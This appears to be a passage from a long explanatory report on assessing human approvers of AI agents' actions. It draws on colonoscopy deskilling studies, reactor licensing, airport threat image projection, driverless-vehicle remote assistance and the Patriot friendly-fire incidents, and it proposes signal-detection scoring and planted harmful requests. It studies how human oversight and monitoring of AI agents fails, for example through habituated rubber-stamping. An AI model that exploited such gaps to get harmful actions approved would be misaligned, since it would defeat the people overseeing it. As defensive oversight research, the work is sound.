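Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 people, nine of them senior, and even the senior interviewees differed widely in how they supervised agents. One set limits in advance on which directories and commands the agent could use. Another refused any command that needed administrator rights. A third let the agent run and hoped for the best. A fourth described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding "I'm not going to read anything", planning instead to test the result and ship it if it worked.

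In an interview study summarised by Salerno and colleagues, Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted oversight habits into four kinds: setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. A developer who relies on reviewing afterwards may supervise code well but still be poor at approving deletions, because the database rows are already gone by the time of the review.

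Nobody has shown that senior developers are better or worse at approving agent actions than junior ones. Salerno and colleagues did not ask about seniority in their larger survey, and Wu and colleagues do not report approval habits by job title. The interviews are still a reason not to assume that a job title guarantees a particular way of working.

The studies also suggest that workload causes poor review, whatever the reviewer's title. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least half of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more taxing tended to agree more strongly.

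### Can skill fade after AI arrives?

A competent approver may become less competent within a year. The best-known evidence that working with AI can reduce skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

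*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. After the tool arrived, it was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those done without AI in the three months after.

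The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the tool may become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

Critics have offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem and attribute the increase to Poland suspending its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The mix of patients may therefore have changed too. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,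 adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

Another figure in the paper is also a reason for caution. When the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. This difference could be due to chance, but it is roughly what we would expect if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time, even if no one had lost skill.

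A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

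| | Poland: experienced doctors | Norway: experienced doctors | Norway: less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, later | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| When the later examinations took place | During the months of AI use | After AI was removed | After AI was removed |

The last row may explain much of the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might disappear once people work alone again. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the tool while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and after adjustment for the kinds of patients they saw, their later rate was no different from their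 first.

The two studies leave the size of the effect very uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs testing, and the Polish team calls its work hypothesis-generating. Colonoscopy also differs from action approval because the doctors had to search for something without help, whereas an approver judges a proposal already on the screen. Neither study measured how well doctors spotted the AI's mistakes.

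Still, the colonoscopy figures suggest that people with the same qualification and long practice can perform very differently, and that an employer would not know without measuring them. All six of the experienced Norwegian doctors had done more than 1,000 procedures, but before they used AI their individual rates ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%. Differences between their patients explain only some of that spread.

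### Must an approver keep doing the work?

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, argues that automating a task makes people worse at overseeing it. People need skill in a task to judge how well a machine does it, and they lose that skill when the machine does the task and they stop practicing. A better machine takes over more of the work, so its overseers become less able to catch the errors that remain. By the article's test, a good overseer could still do the job without the AI.

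The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point about industrial control rooms in 1983. Wu and colleagues apply it to coding agents, arguing that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures.

The argument depends on whether approving requests gives people practice in the skill they need to do it well. It might, to some degree, if they check each request. An engineer who reads thirty database commands a day, runs the counts and thinks about the results is practising something close to what the billing deletion requires, while one who approves all thirty at a glance is not. Since harmful requests are rare, neither engineer gets much feedback on how well they would catch one. The argument is therefore stronger for approvers who have stopped checking, and usage records suggest that there are many of them.

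Some loss of skill is also harmless. In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from what they call skill reallocation, in which a tool reliably takes over part of a task and people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things. They compare this with the effect of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or misleading. For example, a billing engineer may forget the exact wording of a deletion command without any harm, but forgetting that a customer can buy the same product twice in a day could cause harm.

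The World Economic Forum's test is useful but incomplete. Someone who could not repair the duplicate charges by hand would probably struggle to see what was wrong with the agent's repair. But many people who can do a job still miss errors when a machine does it, as the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did. The article also claims that many of today's overseers could no longer do the work unaided, but gives no data on how many.

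Its main remedy is structured practice without the system, which van de Sande and colleagues also recommend for doctors. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A company could make this practice part of the job by having its billing engineers occasionally do a repair by hand on a copy of the database, from finding the duplicates to restoring a row they had deleted by mistake. This would take up some of the time that the agent saves, so it makes most sense for the few people who approve high-risk actions.

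The letter also proposes that hospitals measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Approvers could similarly do one exercise repairing the billing records alone and another judging an agent's proposed repairs. An engineer might do well on the first and badly on the second. The students in Berlin learned to catch only the kinds of failure they had met in training, so practice without the agent would probably maintain an engineer's knowledge of databases without making them better at noticing the agent's mistakes.

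## How other occupations qualify people to supervise machines

Nuclear plants, airports and armies have long had to decide who is fit to supervise a machine that can do serious harm. Their methods range from government licensing to showing screeners fake weapons on their monitors during ordinary shifts. Little evidence shows that people who pass these tests later perform well.

### Licensing reactor operators

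In the United States, anyone who works the controls of a commercial nuclear reactor, or directs the people who do, must hold a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Trainees may work the controls without one only while a licence holder directs them in person. These rules are in *Operators' Licenses* (1987), usually called Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations' title on energy, which the NRC has amended many times. The NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing in July 2026, but Power Magazine's list of the affected parts does not include Part 55.

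People cannot apply for a licence themselves. The plant that will employ them must request the examination, certify that it needs another operator and confirm that the candidate has completed its training and is medically fit. Candidates must also have carried out, at the plant or on a simulator, at least five significant control operations that changed the reactor's power or the strength of its chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort* describes a class of twenty workers at the Vogtle plant in Georgia who began preparing nearly two years before the exams. Ten of them sat the exams in spring 2011.

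The written examination for reactor operators samples 14 topics, from reactor physics to emergency procedures. Senior operators, who direct the others, are tested on seven more, including how to choose the right procedure when something abnormal happens. Candidates also take an operating test, partly on a simulator and partly during a walk through the plant. This test samples 13 abilities, such as recognising alarms, controlling the reactor in an emergency and working as part of the control room team. The questions and exercises draw on an analysis of what operators at that plant do and on reports of past incidents. A company could prepare a test for approvers in the same way, by first listing the decisions they make and the requests that have nearly caused harm.

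| Test | Who sets it | Who marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Written examination for a first licence | The plant, with NRC approval, or the NRC | The plant or the NRC |
| Operating test for a first licence | The plant, with NRC approval, or the NRC | The NRC |
| Written examination for requalification, at least every two years | The plant, within a programme the NRC has approved | The plant, unless the NRC gives its own |
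| Operating test for requalification, every year | The plant, within a programme the NRC has approved | The plant, unless the NRC gives its own |

An employer can therefore write every test but cannot mark the practical one that decides whether someone gets a first licence. This is a sensible safeguard because a plant short of operators has a reason to mark leniently. A company that needs a queue of agent requests cleared has the same reason, so it might ask another team to mark its approvers' tests.

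The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* requires examiners to agree in advance what counts as failing a critical task. It gives an example of an unusable standard, which is to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. A candidate who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have met it. On the simulator, one critical error loses a candidate three points and a second means failure, according to an NRC presentation on the current standards. An examiner can also recommend failing someone for a single error with serious safety consequences, even if their marks would normally be enough to pass. This makes it less likely that a dangerous mistake will be obscured by a good average, as happened in Skitka's experiment.

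A licence covers only the plant it names, or occasionally several plants, and it lapses after six years or when the operator leaves that employer. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts (or five twelve-hour ones) in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. The standard requalification programme includes practice on up to 27 listed operations and faults, such as the failure of an automatic system that controls the chain reaction. Operators practise some every year and the rest every two years. The simulator must respond as the real plant would, and if candidates use it for their five control operations, it must also reproduce the plant's latest load of fuel.

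No published study appears to show that operators who do well in these exams run reactors more safely than those who barely pass. Such a study would be hard to do because people who fail never operate a reactor, so researchers can't compare them with those who pass, and serious accidents are too rare to reveal differences between individuals. The main argument for the exams is that they closely resemble the job. That is a good reason to trust a simulator test more than a certificate of attendance, but it doesn't show how much the exams improve safety.

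### Fake threats in real luggage

Airport screeners have a similar problem with rare events. They look at X-ray images of bags and decide which to stop, but so few bags contain a bomb or a gun that a screener's real finds are weak evidence of how well they search. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and then sees a message that it was fictional or that they missed one.

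The idea is older than airport screening. In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent, whom Schwaninger and Wales quote in *One year later*, discussed the efficiency of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. At airports, the projected images are meant to keep screeners alert and to test them. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how the images are used to measure how well screeners detect threats. Many countries require the system, and airports also use the scores to identify screeners who are not good enough at the job.

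The scores need careful handling if someone's job may depend on them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough results for a proper statistical analysis and drawing the images from a large library that represents the items screeners must find. Some images, such as a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag, are much harder than others, so a screener who happens to get several of them may score lower than an equally skilled colleague.

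Another difficulty is that projected images can look unrealistic. Screeners who rated a representative sample judged that 24% of the images contained visible flaws and 26% showed an unrealistic situation. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could make the method less effective. If screeners can identify a projected image by its flaws, a high score may partly measure skill at recognising a test.

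Training seems to help airport security screeners. At many airports, they practise with software that gets harder as they improve. Researchers funded by Canada's air transport security authority compared training records with scores on a separate X-ray test, both between screeners and over time. Scores for detecting guns, knives, homemade bombs and other prohibited items rose strongly with training. These are only test results, though, and screeners who choose to train more may also be more motivated.

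Some of the skill seems much harder to teach. The psychologist Adrian Schwaninger and his colleagues tested 134 novices and 134 working screeners and found large differences in how well people coped with awkward angles, overlapping objects and cluttered bags. Practice improved this ability only moderately. Screeners' test scores also correlated above 0.5 with how well they detected projected threats at work. A correlation of 0.5 means the scores account for about a quarter of the variation in detection between people.

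That is the best evidence from any of these occupations that a test predicts performance on the job. It is not proof, because detecting projected threats is not the same as detecting real ones, and the two measures use similar images. Still, it suggests airports should select people with the right visual ability as well as train them. The same may be true of approvers, but nobody seems to have tested whether some people have a lasting talent for judging agent requests.

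### Remote staff for driverless vehicles

People who assist driverless cars remotely do work much closer to an approver's, because they respond to a machine's requests for decisions. For example, if a car stops behind a broken-down lorry and requests permission to cross a solid line to get past, a remote assistant checks the camera feed and answers. Under California's rules, a remote assistant can give the vehicle advice or a new goal, while a remote driver can steer and brake.

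California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for both jobs in April 2026 and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately and others later. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the detailed requirements, which the DMV also applies to vehicles in commercial service.

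A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, general training and extra training for each type of request they will handle. The training must cover the automated driving system, the software the assistant uses and when to pass a problem to someone else. The manufacturer must assess what the assistant has learned and judge whether they are ready for a specific type of request before certifying them for it. It must keep an up-to-date list of who is certified for each type, and it may assign a request only to someone listed for that type.

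This improves on the earlier rule. Under the California Code of Regulations, a manufacturer had to give the DMV an outline of its course for remote operators and the date each person completed it. A company could presumably have met that requirement with attendance records alone. Applied to AI agents, the new approach would stop the company from sending the billing deletion to an engineer it had certified only for changes to network settings.

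The rules are much weaker on independent checks of the training. The manufacturer designs the training, marks the assessment and issues the certificate, and the DMV sets no pass mark. Remote drivers also need a permit from the DMV and a good driving record, and the manufacturer must explain how it will manage their fatigue. Giving advice is presumably less dangerous than steering, but an assistant who wrongly tells a car that a road is clear could still cause a crash.

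Germany has relied more on formal qualifications. Under a 2021 law, a driverless vehicle that cannot continue normally can propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who decides whether to release it. This is very close to action approval. A 2022 ordinance implementing the law required these supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence and training from the manufacturer. A degree is easy to check, but it is a poor substitute for a test on proposed manoeuvres, because someone who knows how a car's brakes work may still miss a cyclist at the edge of a camera image.

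There appears to be no published evidence that certified remote assistants make fewer mistakes than uncertified ones, or that engineers make better supervisors. Manufacturers could look for such evidence by recording each request, the answer and what the vehicle did next, then comparing people's assessment results with the quality of their later decisions.

### Certified crews and the Patriot missile

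The US Army already had a certification system for the crews of its Patriot air defence batteries when they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Patriot detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can fire at them. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the two incidents.

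The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery guarding an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing the two men on board. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, stresses that several problems together caused the deaths.

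Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone made them ready. About ten days later, radar interference created a false missile track. The tactical director, an officer who coordinated several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no real target to find, the missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

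The crews' trust in the system helps explain both incidents, but the tactical director also misunderstood what the order would set off. Someone approving an AI agent's actions could easily make the same mistake. For example, an engineer might approve a connection to the production database as harmless preparation, forgetting a standing rule that lets the agent run any Python script once it is connected.

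*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the general who asked for the investigation was worried about the crews' "absolute trust in automation". The Army had taught the crews to trust Patriot without question, so Hawley does not mainly blame them. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, which he thought was unjustified.

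In his view, the training was too short for such a complicated system, and the Army had made matters worse after the 1991 Gulf War by cutting training and using less experienced crews. The Army also concentrated on certifying crews for duty and came to judge readiness by success in rote drills, which had known right answers, although the dangerous cases were ambiguous. In an information paper written a few months after the incidents, the U.S. Army (2003) also complained that units' focus on a crew qualification called Table VIII limited what they could do.

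Air defence crews had too little practice with hard cases where the system might be wrong. Hawley and colleagues distinguish routine expertise, for when everything works as it should, from adaptive expertise, for when the automation is unreliable or the situation is confusing. They add that air defence training in general suffered from poor job analysis, vague performance standards and too little feedback. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, called for training on confusing scenarios that included surprises. For approvers, this would mean sometimes practising on requests with faults unlike any example from the course.

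The two incidents show that an organisation can measure readiness conscientiously and still measure the wrong thing. A drill that rewards a crew for quickly following the correct procedure may even strengthen the habit of accepting whatever the machine reports. The incidents do not show that certification was useless. Every crew on duty needed it, so there was no uncertified group for comparison, and the causes included the system's design and the commanders' decisions.

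The Army later added cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question Patriot's classifications. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course that researchers developed to introduce less experienced crew members to complex situations. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was hardly any longer than before and that similar incidents still occurred in trials, especially when events departed from the script. The students in Berlin had the same limitation.

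By then, Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for the job would be. He argues that people are very bad at watching a machine for long periods and then intervening at the right moment, and that it is in many ways unreasonable to expect them to do so reliably. If he is right, a better test would mostly show how many people fail it. His argument applies most strongly to someone who watches an agent work and tries to stop it in time. An approver is usually better placed because the agent waits for a decision. The billing engineer can take ten minutes to count the rows, whereas Patriot crews might have had seconds to decide.

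### How well do these models fit AI agents?

A six-year licence makes sense for reactor operators because the plant changes slowly. The developer of an AI agent may replace its model several times a year, and each version can make different mistakes. Fully requalifying approvers after every release would be impractical if it took even a small fraction of the time reactor operators spend preparing.

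This objection is serious but not decisive, because much of what an approver needs to know has little to do with the agent. The billing engineer has to know which database is live, how refunds work and whether anyone has ever restored a backup. None of this changes when the company switches to a new model. A company could tie the main qualification to the systems on which the agent acts, much as the NRC ties a licence to a plant, and add a short exercise based on each new version's typical errors. California's rules split training into general and specific parts, which would suit this arrangement.

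The short exercise would still matter, because a better agent can be harder to check. If an old version often wrote clumsy queries, an approver may have learned to treat clumsiness as a warning sign, and might therefore miss the error when a new version writes a well-written query that deletes the same 72 legitimate charges.

Experts can also list what might go wrong in a reactor or what a scanner operator should look for. The NRC can require practice on a loss of coolant, and an airport can build an image library of guns, knives and bombs. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an agent can go wrong, and an attacker may be looking for new ones. The consequences are easier to list than the causes. For example, a billing database can lose correct records because a command deletes them, overwrites them or restores an old copy over them, whichever model proposed the command. A test could sample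 from these outcomes. It should also include a few cases that fit none of them, because even a familiar system can fail in unexpected ways. The Army had used Patriot for almost twenty years when interference produced a false track that misled the crews.

The range of an agent's work is a bigger problem. A reactor operator is qualified for one plant, but an agent can repair a database in the morning and propose a supplier payment in the afternoon. A single licence to approve agent actions would be as broad as a licence to operate any industrial machine. California's solution is to certify people for particular types of request, but this works only if the system sorts requests correctly. The billing deletion looks like a database task, but the mistake in it concerns what customers bought. Someone certified only in databases might confidently approve it, so the company would need an approver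 who knows both subjects or one from each field.

Projected threats do not transfer easily either. Software can instantly add a gun to an X-ray image of a bag because screeners can mostly judge the image without other context. An agent's request follows from earlier steps, so a planted request would need a believable history. Without one, approvers might recognise it as a test, as screeners might when an image contains an obvious flaw.

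The expense of a reactor licence is easier to justify because few people hold one and the possible harm is enormous. Most agent actions could do far less harm. Even the NRC's guidance allows new applicants to propose alternatives to the standard examination methods. A company with five people who can approve changes to its production database could reasonably test each of them every year on a copy of that database. It would gain much less from testing 500 engineers this way if they only approve edits to their own files.

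## How an approver's readiness could be measured

An organisation measuring readiness needs a score that approvers cannot improve just by approving or rejecting everything. It also needs to test them on enough harmful requests to rule out luck, and few of these come up in ordinary work. In 2026, several groups proposed planting simulated harmful requests among the real ones, designed to do no damage if approved. The statistics behind such tests are well established, but nobody appears to have shown that approvers who pass one make fewer serious mistakes at work.

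### Why accuracy misleads

If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests to change the billing database are harmful, an approver who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A far better approver, who catches nine of the ten harmful requests and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, is right only 90% of the time.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, avoids this problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems. The theory assumes that each request gives the approver some impression of danger. Harmful requests tend to give a stronger impression than sound ones, but the impressions overlap. The approver rejects any request whose impression exceeds a threshold.

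Two numbers then describe the approver. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well they tell harmful requests from sound ones. The decision threshold, c, measures how much evidence of danger they need before they reject. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that must decide whether to act, gives the standard formulas. For approvals they become:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

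c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means the approver cannot tell the two kinds of request apart. A negative c means they reject readily, as in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI systems that check other AI systems' recommendations.

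An approver who catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. If the approver wrongly rejects 40% instead, d′ falls to about 1.53. The table also includes the volunteers who used the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, treated as one person.

| Approver | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | d′ | c | Accuracy with 10 harmful requests in 1,000 |
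|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 60% |
| Volunteers | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 91% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | Undefined | Undefined | 99% |

The volunteers caught half as many harmful requests as the suspicious approver, mostly because they were more reluctant to reject requests. If they had used the suspicious approver's threshold with the same sensitivity, they would have caught about 87% of harmful requests and rejected about 45% of sound ones. A course that raised catch rates from 45% to 87% might therefore have only taught people to reject more often.

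Accuracy can even rise when this happens. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of an AI model that assesses damaged buildings, points out that a lower threshold can improve accuracy with no gain in discrimination if a test contains many dangerous cases. In Hossain and colleagues' study, where half the requests were harmful, the shift just described would have raised the volunteers' accuracy from 68% to 71%. On the billing requests, of which 1% are harmful, it would have cut their accuracy from 91% to 55%.

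The best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are and how serious each mistake is. In theory, total harm is lowest when c × d′ = ln(r × h), where r is the number of sound requests per harmful one and h is the harm from a wrong rejection divided by the harm from a wrong approval. Suppose a bad deletion is 1,000 times as serious as delaying a good repair. The careful approver should then move to a threshold of about −0.90, catching 98.5% of harmful requests and rejecting 35% of sound ones. If a bad deletion is only ten times as serious, the best threshold is about 0.89, which catches 65% of harmful requests and rejects 1.5% of sound ones. Organisations should therefore tell approvers how serious each mistake is before testing them, because otherwise the test partly measures how well they guessed.

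The formulas for sensitivity scores assume a single scale of danger and two bell curves of equal width. But an engineer might always notice when a command targets the wrong database and never notice a mistake about refunds, and a single d′ would average the two. Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which people had to tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. A score of 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

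The correction can make d′ misleadingly high if a test has far more sound requests than harmful ones. Someone who approved all 1,000 billing requests would get a corrected d′ of about 1.6, slightly higher than the suspicious approver's. An organisation should therefore always report the catch rate and false-rejection rate next to d′.

### How many harmful requests a test needs

A perfect score on a short test is only weak evidence that an approver rarely misses harmful requests. Suppose an approver catches all 20 planted harmful requests. Someone who misses 14% of harmful requests would do this about 5% of the time, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the approver's miss rate is below about 14%.

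In general, n catches in a row rule out miss rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. The table shows how quickly the required number of catches grows as the miss rate to be ruled out gets smaller.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Harmful cases needed with no misses | Harmful cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
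| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Tests that allow no misses also fail many good approvers. Someone who misses only 1% of harmful requests has about a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. If the company used 93 harmful requests and allowed one miss, that person would pass about 76% of the time. The company should decide how many misses to allow before the test and limit retakes. Someone who misses 14% of harmful requests has a 5% chance of catching all 20 in a 20-request test, but a 23% chance of doing so at least once if given five attempts.

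Sensitivity is also hard to measure precisely. On a test with 20 harmful and 40 sound requests, the 95% confidence interval around the careful approver's d′ of 2.56 would run from about 1.6 to 3.5. Chance could then explain the gap between the careful and suspicious approvers, though it probably could not if each were tested on 60 harmful and 120 sound requests.

All these figures hold only if the test cases are as varied and difficult as those approvers see at work. Catching 59 commands aimed at production instead of staging would show little about an approver's ability to spot 72 extra rows.

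Ordinary work cannot supply enough harmful requests to measure readiness. If one request in 100 is harmful and an engineer reviews 30 a day, the engineer would need about 200 working days to see 59 harmful requests. If one in 1,000 is harmful, this would take about eight years, and the company would have replaced the agent many times by then. Someone would also have to identify every harmful request afterwards, and any undetected wrong approvals would make the approver's record look better than it was.

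A company therefore has to plant dozens of cases for each approver it assesses. A single case is almost useless because, by the same calculation as above, a tester in Anthropic's experiment who rejected the one dangerous command they saw could still miss up to 95% of such commands.

### Proposals to plant test requests

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes a method in a report for the Australian government. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend testing human oversight directly. For the billing database, their method might work as follows:

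1. The company writes some harmful requests and collects others from past near misses.
2. It establishes the right answer for each. The designers already know it for a request they wrote. For a historical request, reviewers work it out with as much time and information as they need.
3. It places the requests among real ones.
4. It records which of them approvers catch under their normal workload.
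5. It compares those decisions with the results of the unhurried review.

The comparison could also help a company decide what to fix. Suppose its approvers catch 27 of 30 harmful requests when they have plenty of time, but only 18 of 30 similar ones during a normal day. More training might help with the three they miss even without time pressure. The other nine misses suggest a problem with workload, interruptions or a poor screen. However, unhurried reviewers also make mistakes. Reid and colleagues present the method as a way to find which known types of failure reviewers miss, so it would not reveal a type that nobody had thought of.

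*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft of a proposal for banks, sorts agents into tiers of autonomy. In one tier, a person approves every significant action, and a bank can claim that tier only if its logs show that the approvals are substantive. If people approve by reflex, the agent is reclassified into a higher-autonomy tier, regardless of its settings.

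Part of the evidence is a "habituation" test, which checks whether reviewers have become so used to approving proposals that they no longer look at them. The bank periodically inserts materially wrong proposals, blocks them before they take effect, and counts how many the reviewers catch. This has an advantage over a test that affects only the employee's record, because the bank can also use the results to restrict the agent. If billing approvers kept missing planted deletions, the bank would have to recognise that its agent had little real supervision, and could take away its permission to delete.

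AI companies could use a similar measure for decisions such as whether to release a model. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research (2026) propose that companies disclose the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that staff override. They also propose a combined measure, the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and people. According to the paper, nobody has run or published such a test on the staff who review what AI monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment does not fill this gap because it involved hired testers and ordinary permission prompts.

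The combined measure is the better guide to overall safety, but it can hide weak human review. Anthropic's classifier and testers together would have stopped almost 90% of dangerous commands, less than one percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone.

Planted tests have a precedent in clinical laboratories as well as in airport screening. Pistillo and colleagues note that US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

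### What approval records can hide

Companies already log every approval, so they may prefer to judge approvers from those logs. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long approvers take, how often they edit a proposal and how often they reject one. Reid and colleagues add the number of approvals per hour, the age of the queue and how often approvers pass a case to someone else.

| Record | Possible warning sign | What it can hide |
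|---|---|---|
| Time before deciding | Approval of a large deletion in two seconds | A prompt left open during a phone call, or a person who looked without noticing |
| Edits | No changes to any command for months | Trivial edits, or an agent whose commands needed none |
| Rejections | A very long run of approvals | Rejections made at random, or a period with no harmful requests |
| Approvals per hour | A sudden increase | Easier requests or a better screen |
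| Catch rate on planted requests | Several misses | Tests that were too few, too easy or recognisable |

An approver who takes longer isn't necessarily more careful, although participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did spend longer on defects they caught. They went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Typing speed, mouse movement, eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably separate successes from failures. A company that used keyboard activity to measure engagement could mark down its most thoughtful approvers.

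Changes in approval rates over time are also ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review code from AI agents, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from Devin, Cognition's coding agent. Among reviewers whose rates changed by at least five points, 65% approved more often and 35% less often. The paper favours habituation as the explanation because reviewers also put less effort into comments. But reviewers would also approve more often and put less effort into comments if the code had improved.

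*Habituation at the Gate* suggests showing reviewers their own approval trend next to data on defects that appeared later. This would help distinguish habit from justified trust, at least for faults that eventually surface. The paper also recommends auditing long runs of approvals. That is reasonable, but penalizing approvers for such runs would not be, because if 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect approver still has a 37% chance of approving all of any given 100 consecutive requests.

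Logs are better evidence of poor review than of good review. An engineer who approved the 1,912-row deletion within two seconds of seeing it almost certainly didn't run the count, but one who waited three minutes may not have run it either. Logs can therefore justify a closer look at an approver, but they are a poor basis for qualifying one.

Reid and colleagues also recommend asking reviewers to reconstruct what the agents did in a completed piece of work, why they did it, on what evidence, and where someone could have stepped in. The organisation then measures how accurate the reconstruction is and how long it takes. This would show whether an approver can follow an agent's history, which they must do to spot a forbidden step several actions back. But someone who can explain a deletion afterwards may still miss the problem while five other requests are waiting.

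### Designing a realistic test

Dhanorkar and colleagues say in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that much oversight research relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A readiness test could have the same fault. If an approver normally handles requests between meetings, a test of ten requests in a quiet room will show only what they can do at their best.

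Any measure of readiness should account for workload. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who is reliable up to a set number of reviews and then gets worse. In this model, sending the reviewer more borderline actions can eventually cause them to miss more of the dangerous ones. The reviewer is simulated, so the exact numbers would not apply to a billing team. A company could find its own limit by planting test cases at different points in the day and checking whether approvers catch fewer after, say, 20 requests than after five. It should place the cases at random, since an obviously bad request may make people more alert to the next one.

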